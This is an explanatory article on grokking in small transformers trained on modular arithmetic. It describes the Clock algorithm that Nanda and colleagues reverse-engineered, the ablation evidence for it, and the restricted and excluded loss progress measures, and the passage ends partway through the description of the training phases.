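# Grokking and modular-arithmetic circuits: interpretability research on a laptop budget

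## What is grokking?

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly, fails for a long time on examples outside the training set, and then starts to answer those correctly too as training continues. Researchers first saw it in small networks trained on puzzles such as modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules.

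The arithmetic networks are small enough for one person to train and analyse, so they are a favourite subject in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers use a network's weights and internal signals to try to work out what it computes. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares them to the fruit flies used in neuroscience, whose wiring researchers can map connection by connection.

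A team at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident while training a small network on arithmetic modulo 97. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the member in charge of the run went on vacation and forgot to stop it. When the others looked again, the network, which had previously only memorized its examples, was answering new ones correctly. The team took the name from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" to mean understanding something so completely that the observer merges with it. An early version of the paper, Power, Burda and colleagues (2021), *Grokking*, went to a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Most later work starts from the fuller version, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), *Grokking*.

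### A table with blanks

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. When the modulus p is 5, all the sums fit in a small table, and five of its cells are blank here.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | | 1 |
| **3** | | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

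Anyone who knows the rule can fill the last blank with 3, because 4 + 4 is 8, and 8 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 3. The network has a harder task because it is given neither the rule nor the numbers. Power and colleagues assigned each number an arbitrary symbol, as if the table above used letters, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes after 2. The network can learn about the symbols only from the filled cells. The researchers compare the task to a Sudoku.

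The real tables are larger. The table modulo 97 has 9,409 cells, and the one modulo 113, which later researchers studied most closely, has 12,769.

### Memorizing, generalizing and the terms for them

The experimenter randomly splits the cells into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which is used only to check its answers. (Power and colleagues call the second set a validation set, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A network that only memorizes the training cells scores 100% on them but does no better than chance on the test set, which is about 1% for arithmetic modulo 97. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. A network generalizes when it also gets the test cells right.

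For each question, the network produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer, so there are 97 logits when p is 97. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

Training reduces the loss, a measure of error, rather than working on accuracy directly. In most of these experiments the loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over the examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of about 4.6. One that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it one chance in ten thousand has a loss of 9.2, twice that of the even spread. Test loss can therefore climb while test accuracy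 stays at chance, because the network assigns more probability to wrong answers. Training loss can keep falling after training accuracy has reached 100%, because larger gaps between the logits push the right answer's probability closer to one.

At each training step, an optimizer, the program that adjusts the network, changes the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) slightly in a direction that lowers the training loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight a little at each step, which makes solutions that need large weights harder to maintain. Power and colleagues set weight decay to 1 in most runs, with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.001. Together these settings take 0.1% off each weight per step, so a weight that did nothing to lower the loss would halve in about 700 steps. Weight decay is a form of regularization, which *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026)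 defines as any technique for preventing overfitting.

### Inside a one-layer transformer

Power and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The easiest one to describe is the simpler version that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained on addition modulo 113. It has a single layer, and most of the analysis in the following sections concerns it, under the name of the mainline model. Its input is three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and its answer comes out at the position of the equals sign. The computation has four stages:

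1. The embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. It is a lookup table with one learned list per symbol. The network adds a further learned list for the symbol's position, first, second or third.
2. Attention moves information between positions. Four attention heads each compute how much weight to give to each of the three positions, then bring a weighted mixture of what they find there to the equals sign. Before this stage, nothing at the equals sign depends on a or b.
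3. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a bank of 512 units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers at its position and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A further matrix of weights turns the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers.
4. The unembedding turns the final 128 numbers into 113 logits, one per possible answer.

Nothing in this design refers to remainders or clocks. All the weights start at random values, and training sets every one of them.

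### Waves on the numbers 0 to p−1

Research on these networks repeatedly uses the fact that any quantity with a value for each number from 0 to p−1 can be written either as a list of p values or as a sum of waves. One such quantity is the output of a single neuron as the input a varies while b stays fixed.

The waves are a constant together with, for each whole number k from 1 to (p−1)/2, the pair

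cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p).

Here x runs from 0 to p−1, p is odd, and k is the frequency, the number of full cycles the wave completes over that range. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, so the 56 cosines, 56 sines and the constant make 113 waves, as many as there are values. This set of waves is the Fourier basis. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* explains that any two different waves in it are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply their values point by point and add the products, you get zero. We can therefore compute each wave's share in a given list of values separately, and the shares together rebuild the list exactly. The conversion from values to shares is called the discrete Fourier transform.

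The cosine with k = 14 and p = 113 equals 1, its peak, at x = 0. It is close to 0 at x = 2, close to −1 at x = 4, close to 0 again at x = 6, and almost back to 1 at x = 8. It completes 14 of these cycles between x = 0 and x = 113, where it is exactly back at its starting point. This suits arithmetic modulo 113, in which 113 and 0 are the same number.

The transform is most useful when a quantity is periodic, because a list of values that rises and falls regularly needs only a few of the 113 waves, while a random list needs nearly all of them. A researcher who applies the transform to a network's weights and finds that only a few waves have large shares therefore has good reason to suspect that the network computes with waves.

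### The first experiments

Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with a width of 128, four attention heads per layer and about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings. They gave it tables for addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials, such as x² + xy + y², all modulo 97. Other tables came from S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the "product" of two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

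Their best-known result concerns division modulo 97, with half of the table used as training data. Training accuracy was near perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and was near perfect only around step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, then fell. The usual practice of stopping when validation loss starts to rise would have ended this run within its first few thousand steps, before the model generalized.

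The million-step delay is an extreme case, and a deliberate one. For this experiment the authors switched weight decay off and extended the training budget tenfold, to show how late generalization can begin. Most of their other runs used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. The mainline model of Nanda and colleagues, trained with weight decay on 30% of its table, reached near-perfect test accuracy after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data. That is still long after it had fitted the training set, but the gap is far smaller. (The two runs differ in task, network and amount of data as well, so weight decay cannot take all the credit.)

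The networks had ample capacity to memorize their training data. One test replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers taken at random from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, even on the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalization. The networks could therefore fit the training set without learning a rule, which makes it more surprising that they learned one at all.

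### What brings generalization forward

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Final accuracy stayed at 100% across a range of training-set sizes, but the network took longer to reach it with less data, whereas in most machine learning less data means a worse final result. For products in S5, with around 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. Grokking in the strict sense therefore happens close to the smallest amount of data from which the network can generalize within its budget.

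Weight decay helped more than any other change that Power and colleagues tried. On S5, it more than halved the data needed to generalize within 100,000 steps compared with most of the alternatives, which included dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and various kinds of added noise. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values also worked, though less well than pulling them towards zero. Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. The network also needed a learning rate within a range spanning about a factor of ten to generalize at all.

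Increasing weight decay helps only up to a point. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small models on a simpler task with strings of ones and zeros. With too little weight decay, the models only memorized the training data, and with more, they grokked. With more still, training and test loss fell together, without a delay. Too much stopped the models from learning anything. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that weight decay is the dominant factor and is likewise effective only within a middle range.

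Researchers disagree on whether grokking requires weight decay, as Bertolotti and Cazzola note. In the division run, a network grokked without it, but Nanda and colleagues trained on less data and saw no grokking without regularization. The size of the training set probably explains much of the conflict. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) note that regularization becomes crucial only as the dataset shrinks, and they trace the failures to grok without it to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

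### Easy tables and impossible ones

Some operations needed much more data than others. Symmetric operations, where swapping x and y leaves the answer unchanged, tended to need less than similar operations without that symmetry. Power and colleagues suspected that the architecture partly explains this, since a transformer can produce a symmetric function just by ignoring the order of its inputs.

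Subtraction and division needed about the same amount, for a mathematical reason. When p is prime, every nonzero number modulo p is a power of one particular number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. To multiply 4 by 3, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. Since the cycle has length four, exponent 5 is the same as exponent 1, so the answer is 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo p is therefore addition modulo p−1 with the symbols renamed, and division is subtraction modulo p−1 with the same renaming. A network that receives arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the renamed operations from the originals.

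The network also generalized on a hybrid operation, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, so the rule did not have to be a single algebraic formula. But it failed on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorized the training cells but never generalized within the training limit, even with 95% of the table to learn from. A longer run or another network might do better, as the experiment set only one limit on training time.

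### A circle in the weights

Power and colleagues examined the weights of the output layer, which contain one list of numbers for each possible answer. They plotted the lists in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. For addition modulo 97, the answers formed a ring, although no one had built that arrangement into the network. Lines drawn from each number to the one 8 places later followed the ring around. For S5, the permutations fell into clusters that matched cosets, which are families of permutations defined by the group's subgroups. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

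A plot like this is suggestive, but it doesn't explain how the network computes its answers. The ring shows how the network stores the possible answers, and many different procedures could use that arrangement. Orderly structure also doesn't guarantee generalization. Pearce and colleagues later trained a small model that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing, even though its embeddings still had periodic patterns.

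*Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* offers one possible explanation for the delay in generalization. In one experiment, many networks were trained on S5 until about half had generalized. The sharpness of each network's solution was then measured by how steeply the loss rises when the weights shift slightly. Networks in flatter regions had higher validation accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.80 between sharpness and accuracy. This was a preliminary check on one dataset, and the correlation cannot establish whether flatness causes generalization or merely accompanies it.

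In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) asked three questions: how these networks generalize at all, why the time required rises sharply as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, and under what conditions the delay occurs. The problem is clearest in the division run, where the network fit every training example within a thousand steps and then had no training errors left to correct. It was unclear what the network had learned by the millionth step, and why it had taken so long.

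## How does a small transformer add numbers modulo 113, and how do we know?

By the end of training, the mainline model adds two numbers by turning each into an angle, adding the angles, and giving the highest score to the answer whose angle matches the total. Nanda and colleagues found this procedure by studying the trained network's weights and its activations, the values it computes for a given input. They then tested their explanation by replacing or deleting parts of the network and measuring how the loss changed.

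### The network and its training

The mainline model represents each input number as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1. Multiplying the embedding matrix by this list picks out one column, which is the number's embedding. Each of the four attention heads works with 32 numbers, a quarter of the network's width of 128. The 512 neurons use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

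Nanda and colleagues left out LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that rescales each signal by a measure of its size and would have complicated the algebra. They also gave the embedding and unembedding separate weights, so the network could represent its possible answers differently from its inputs.

The training set was 30% of the table, or about 3,830 sums. Each training step used the whole set, so one step was one epoch (one pass through the training data). The optimizer was AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the step that lowers the loss, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. After 40,000 epochs, the model had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%.

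From the equals sign, each head in the trained network directs only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention back to the equals sign, and removing that share does not affect performance. Each head therefore effectively divides its attention between a and b, which made the network easier to analyse.

The researchers also tested the skip connections, which add a stage's input to its output and so let information bypass the stage. Cutting the one around the MLP left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, nearly four times the original but still tiny, so they decided to ignore it. They could not ignore the skip connection around the attention heads, because cutting it raised the loss to 19.1. Cutting out the heads themselves raised the loss to 24.3. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

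Without the bypass, only two matrices lie between the neurons and the logits. Their product is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns, which Nanda and colleagues call the neuron-logit map. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 neuron outputs, and the map contains the weights.

### Addition as rotation

Adding modulo 113 is like turning a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0 to 112. To add b to a, the pointer starts at mark a and moves forward b marks. If it passes 112, it continues from 0, so it ends at (a + b) mod 113 without any division. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, the paper's lead author, describes modular addition as equivalent to combining rotations of a circle.

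A network can represent a point on a circle by the cosine and sine of its angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a has the angle wa. When k is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the dial. When k is 14, each number is 14 marks past the previous one, but each still has its own mark because 113 is prime and so shares no factor with 14.

Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication. It is now usually known as the Clock algorithm, the name in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which distinguishes it from a different circle-based method, the Pizza algorithm. It works as follows:

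1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the neuron-logit map computes
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The same map adds up these cosines over the key frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

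(The paper prints the first product in the cosine identity as cos(wa)cos(wa). The correct term is cos(wa)cos(wb), as above.)

The cosine of w(a+b−c) works as a score because it measures how close the pointer is to zero after turning forward by a and b and back by c. For the right answer, a+b−c is 0 or 113, so the pointer returns to zero and the cosine is 1. Every other c leaves the pointer elsewhere on the dial, where the cosine is below 1.

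Most of this is easy for a neural network. It needs the sine at only 113 points, so it can store the values in a lookup table. The readout is also easy. For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights and do the rest with a matrix multiplication. The hard part, as Nanda explains on AXRP, is multiplying the waves for a by the waves for b. Both factors change with the input, and a matrix of fixed weights can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, not products.

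### An example modulo 7

We can follow the whole calculation with a smaller modulus, such as 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2. We start with frequency 1, where one step on the dial is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees.

The number 5 has an angle of 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The number 4 has an angle of 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities then give

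cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223

sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is two steps round the dial, so the angle already represents the answer, 2. The readout compares this angle with each candidate's angle. For c = 3, at 154.3 degrees, the score is (−0.223)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434), or 0.62. The table gives the scores for all seven candidates at this frequency and at frequency 2, where each step on the dial is twice as large.

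| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

At frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are close behind at 0.62. At frequency 2 those neighbours score badly, and the wrong answers that score well, 5 and 6, are the ones that scored lowest at frequency 1. Adding the two scores therefore increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

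### Why one frequency is not enough

With 113 marks on the dial, the neighbours are much closer. A single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answers about 0.9985, a gap of about 0.0015. The gap is the same for every frequency, but which wrong answers are nearest changes. At frequency 14 they are the ones 8 places from the right answer, because 8 steps of 14 marks make 112, one short of a full turn.

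Nanda and colleagues show how other frequencies rule out these wrong answers. Eight places from the right answer, the wave with frequency 14 is at 0.998 but the one with frequency 35 is at −0.990, so they nearly cancel. Sixteen places away, both waves are high, at 0.994 and 0.961, but the wave with frequency 52 is at −0.65 and lowers the total. (The paper prints −0.56, apparently with two digits swapped.) If all five key frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59.

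The gap matters because the softmax, as Nanda notes on AXRP, can in principle pick out the largest logit but does so poorly when the runner-up is very close. A network could compensate by making all its logits larger. To reach the mainline model's loss with one frequency, it would have to scale the wave to a height of roughly 10,000, whereas five equal waves would need a height of only about 7 each. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training with it favors using several frequencies.

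It is less clear why this network uses only five frequencies. With all 56 weighted equally, the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5, a far larger lead than five frequencies give. Nanda describes the particular frequencies as basically arbitrary, and other training runs ended up with different ones.

### Where the multiplication happens

Attention can multiply because the weights that a head gives to a and b, and the content that it reads from them, both depend on the input. If the share that goes to a is A, and the head reads v(a) and v(b), then its output is A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b). The same expression can be written as

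½(v(a) + v(b)) + (A − ½)(v(a) − v(b)).

The last term is a product of two quantities that vary with the input. In the mainline model, Nanda and colleagues found that A is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)),

where α and β are constants and w belongs to a single frequency for each head. This formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in A, depending on the head. (Variance explained is the share of a quantity's variation that a formula reproduces, so 100% would be a perfect match.) If v(a) contains cos(wa), the product of the two brackets contains −2α cos(wa)cos(wb), which is the kind of term that the cosine identity needs.

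The formula is surprisingly simple, given that attention passes through its own softmax. Because this softmax divides attention between only two positions, it is an S-shaped curve. In the trained network, a straight line approximates it well, explaining 97.5% of the variance. When the researchers replaced the curve with a straight line, test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

Only two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two both follow frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so when one attends more to a, the other attends more to b by almost the same amount. Both read nearly the same content, so their products cancel, and together they output v(a) + v(b), an amplified copy of the waves from the embedding. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses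 these two heads to compensate.

The attention heads therefore supply products at two of the five key frequencies. The neurons must do most of the multiplication for the other three, 14, 41 and 42.

A ReLU neuron has no operation for multiplying, but the bend at zero in its output produces products as a side effect. Writing x for wa and y for wb, a neuron that adds the two cosines and a constant gives roughly

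ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos x + 0.695 cos y + 0.43 cos x cos y.

When both cosines are 1, the neuron outputs 2.5 and the formula gives 2.53. When both are −1, the neuron outputs 0 and the formula gives −0.25. The match is rough because the formula leaves out the faster waves in the true output. Without the bend, the neuron would output a constant plus two separate cosines, with no product of the two.

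The product comes with three other, unneeded terms, so the readout has to combine many neurons to cancel them. On AXRP, Nanda says the neurons fall into one cluster per key frequency. Every neuron in a cluster is approximately a mixture of the same nine terms: a constant, the four separate waves in a and b, and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. Only two combinations of these terms, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), affect the logits.

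### Waves throughout the network

Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence that the network uses this algorithm rather than some other method, starting with the periodic patterns that first suggested it.

They applied the discrete Fourier transform to the embedding to measure how much of each wave is present in each of its 128 numbers as the input runs from 0 to 112. They then combined the 128 results into one size per frequency. Only 6 of the 56 frequencies had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Similar sizes across all 56 would have been strong evidence against any wave-based algorithm.

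The pattern continues after the embedding. One head's attention rises and falls with frequency 35 as a and b change, and one neuron's output does so with frequency 42. For the logits, the researchers used a two-dimensional version of the transform, whose components are products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Of the 12,769 components, 20 were of significant size. These were the four products of a sine or cosine in a and a sine or cosine in b with the same frequency, for each of the five key frequencies.

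This is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, and the paper calls it suggestive. It is consistent with more than one algorithm, as is the ring that Power and colleagues plotted.

### Ten directions from the neurons to the logits

The Clock algorithm also implies something more specific about the neuron-logit map. If the logits are sums of cos(w(a+b−c)), the map should contain only a cosine wave and a sine wave in c for each key frequency, or ten patterns in all. A matrix of this size could contain up to 113 independent patterns. When the researchers rebuilt the map from the ten predicted patterns, the norm of the remainder (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was below 0.55% of the original map's norm. The 512 neurons therefore affect the logits almost entirely through ten weighted sums of their outputs.

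The algorithm also predicts what those ten sums should be. The sum that feeds the cosine wave at frequency 14, for example, should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)). Measured over all pairs of inputs, it came to

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

plus smaller terms. The two coefficients are nearly equal and have opposite signs, as the identity requires. This result was by no means guaranteed. Two equal coefficients with the same sign would have meant that the network was computing cos(w(a−b)), the cosine of the difference, and clearly unequal ones would have meant a mixture of the sum and the difference. In this case the mixture is about 44.1 parts of the sum to 0.5 parts of the difference. Across the ten directions, a single multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

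To check the whole chain, Nanda and colleagues approximated the logits by a weighted sum of five cosines, one per key frequency. With five adjustable coefficients, the approximation explained 95% of the variance in the full set of 113 × 113 × 113 logits, more than 1.4 million numbers. When they replaced the real logits with the approximate ones, test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This evidence is much harder to explain away than the periodic patterns, because it includes the signs and relative sizes required by the trigonometric identities. It shows that the neurons together contain the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and that the network uses these values to score the answers.

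### Individual neurons

In the mainline model, most neurons' outputs depend mainly on a single key frequency. The tests above don't establish this, because a network could pass them all with every neuron contributing a little to every frequency. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency, the nine-term mixture Nanda lists on AXRP. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the fit with the best single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

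They then grouped these 433 neurons by frequency and traced how each group affected the logits. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine waves of frequency 14, and the other groups behave the same way. The description of five calculations running side by side would have been wrong if neurons that respond to one frequency had fed the readout of another.

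The division into groups lets researchers study one frequency at a time, but the algorithm doesn't require it. Neurons that mixed several frequencies could still have produced the right ten sums.

### Removing and replacing parts

A network may not depend on the patterns found in its weights, so Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether it does. They deleted parts of the model, or replaced them with the corresponding parts of the Clock algorithm, and measured the loss again.

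| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions in the neuron outputs | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete the ten readout directions from the neuron outputs | 5.27 |

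Deleting the ten directions made the network perform worse than one that gives every answer the same probability. If the model had also kept a usable table of memorized sums, or had a second way to add, some of its performance should have survived. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm, so none of the five is redundant.

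The opposite test kept only the key frequencies, deleting all but 40 of the 12,769 components of the logits, and loss fell by 70%. Loss would have risen if the deleted components had been helping the model reach correct answers. Nanda and colleagues later based two measures of training progress on these frequency ablations, called restricted loss and excluded loss.

A 70% fall in loss has no practical value here, because the intact model already gives almost all of its probability to the right answer. The fall also shows that the simplified network is not an exact copy of the real one, which computes the same sum of cosines plus something extra that slightly worsens its answers. The ablations are good evidence that this extra part is unnecessary, but they don't show what it is or how the network produces it.

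On the AXRP podcast, Nanda raises a different problem with the method. For some of these tests, the researchers ran all 12,769 pairs through the network, collected the results in one table, and deleted waves from that table, rather than changing an input or a weight and letting the network compute the consequences. Nanda calls this a "kind of weird thing to do and reasonable to take issue with".

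The objection applies to the tests that remove waves across the whole table of inputs, since no single input contains a wave. It applies less to the tests with the ten readout directions. Those directions are fixed combinations of the 512 neurons, so the same edit can be made to one input at a time before the rest of the network runs. Keeping only these directions halved the loss and deleting them ruined the model's performance, so the main conclusion does not depend on the more questionable wave-removal tests.

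### Other training runs

Nanda and colleagues checked whether the mainline model's solution was a fluke by training four more networks with the same design and different random starting weights. Each learned three or four key frequencies, mostly different from those of the mainline model. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing a network's key frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, much as in the mainline model.

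They repeated the analysis for networks with two layers, for the moduli 53 and 109, and for training sets that covered 40% to 90% of the table. They concluded that every model that trained with weight decay and generalized used a variation of the algorithm. In all but one of these models, a sum of cosines at the key frequencies explained 84% to 99% of the variance in the logits.

The exception was a model that trained on 80% of the table and had only two key frequencies. It was right on more than 99.95% of the test pairs, but the formula explained only 64% of the variation in its logits, so "some variation" of the algorithm is a loose description of what this model does.

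The formula was also a worse fit for networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. With the lightest dropout, which switched off a fifth of the neurons at each step, the networks used eight or nine key frequencies, and the formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in their logits. Their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. The researchers suspect that these models needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its calculations.

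### What the analysis left approximate

The paper's abstract describes the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, which is fair for the overall procedure, though several details remained approximate. The single-frequency description met the researchers' threshold for 433 of the 512 neurons but does not describe the other 79 well. The five cosines leave about 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. The analysis also ignores the bypass around the MLP, which makes a small contribution, since removing it nearly quadruples the loss.

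The largest gap is that Nanda and colleagues did not derive from the weights how the outputs of several hundred neurons, each with its own mixture of wanted and unwanted terms, add up to cos(w(a+b)) with so little left over. They established what goes into the MLP and what the readout takes from it, and the ReLU approximation makes it plausible that neurons can produce the necessary products. But they found the sum by measuring the neurons' outputs for all 12,769 input pairs, which would not be possible for a much larger table. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the 2023 analysis explained the other parts of the network and left the MLP as a black box.

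## What changes inside the network before test accuracy jumps?

The Clock algorithm describes the mainline model at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during training and found that the waves the final algorithm uses had been growing for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose.

### Hidden progress

The idea of looking for such growth comes from work on a different task. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity. The input is a random string of n bits, and the label depends on whether k particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to find those k bits, and a partly correct guess gives it no feedback, because a rule that uses all but one of them matches the label only half the time. If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. The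 error stays near 50% for most of training and then drops quickly.

Barak and colleagues found evidence that networks make gradual progress before their error drops, although from outside the training looks like blind search. Across a million training runs, they saw no successes near the start, which is when a blind search is most likely to succeed because every attempt has the same chance. The time a run took also depended mainly on its random starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. Inside the network, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training grew gradually while the error stayed flat.

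Barak and colleagues call a quantity like this a progress measure, which they define as a number that depends on the state of training and predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues use the term for a metric that comes before a sudden change, is causally linked to it and varies more smoothly. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, requires only that the quantity vary continuously as a mechanism forms. The measures for modular addition do not predict when the network will succeed, which only Barak and colleagues' definition requires.

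### Restricted and excluded loss

Barak and colleagues based their measure on a mathematical analysis of training. Nanda and colleagues instead used what they had learned from taking the finished network apart. Their two main measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, repeat the frequency ablations on each saved copy of the network:

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record the logits. Each possible answer then has its own table of logits, with a row for each a and a column for each b.
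2. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to each table to get the share of each wave product.
3. Set some of the shares to zero. For restricted loss, keep only the constant and the 20 products that belong to the five key frequencies. For excluded loss, remove the key frequencies and keep the rest.
4. Convert the remaining shares back into logits and compute the cross-entropy. For excluded loss, use only the training pairs.

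Restricted loss measures how well the network performs using only the Clock algorithm's waves. Excluded loss measures how well it performs on the training questions without them.

Excluded loss can separate the two solutions because a memorized table has no regular pattern, so it takes nearly all the waves to represent it. In a table of random numbers, 20 of the 12,769 waves would hold about 0.16% of the variation on average, and removing them would change very little. But the finished network fails without those 20. Excluded loss should therefore stay low while the network relies on memorization and rise as it starts to depend on the key frequencies.

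Nanda and colleagues also tracked two supporting measures calculated directly from the weights. The first is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values in a list are equal and close to 1 when one value makes up nearly the whole total. They applied it to the sizes of the Fourier components in the embedding and the neuron-logit map, where a high value means that a few frequencies dominate. The second is the sum of the squared weights.

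The Gini coefficient is the less reliable of the two. In the embedding, it ended between 0.55 and 0.80 for networks that generalized with weight decay, but at only about 0.25 for two dropout networks whose test loss was below 10⁻⁸.

### The three phases of the mainline run

Using these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the mainline run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Gini coefficient |
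|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls | Nearly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | Rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Rises sharply |

During memorization, training loss and excluded loss fall together, which means that the network is fitting the training set without the key frequencies.

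For the next 8,000 epochs, training loss and test loss are both flat, but removing the key frequencies does more and more damage to the network's answers on the training set. The network still gets these sums right, but increasingly by computing them instead of recalling memorized answers. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly over the same period and then more steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both the shift to computing and the cleanup.

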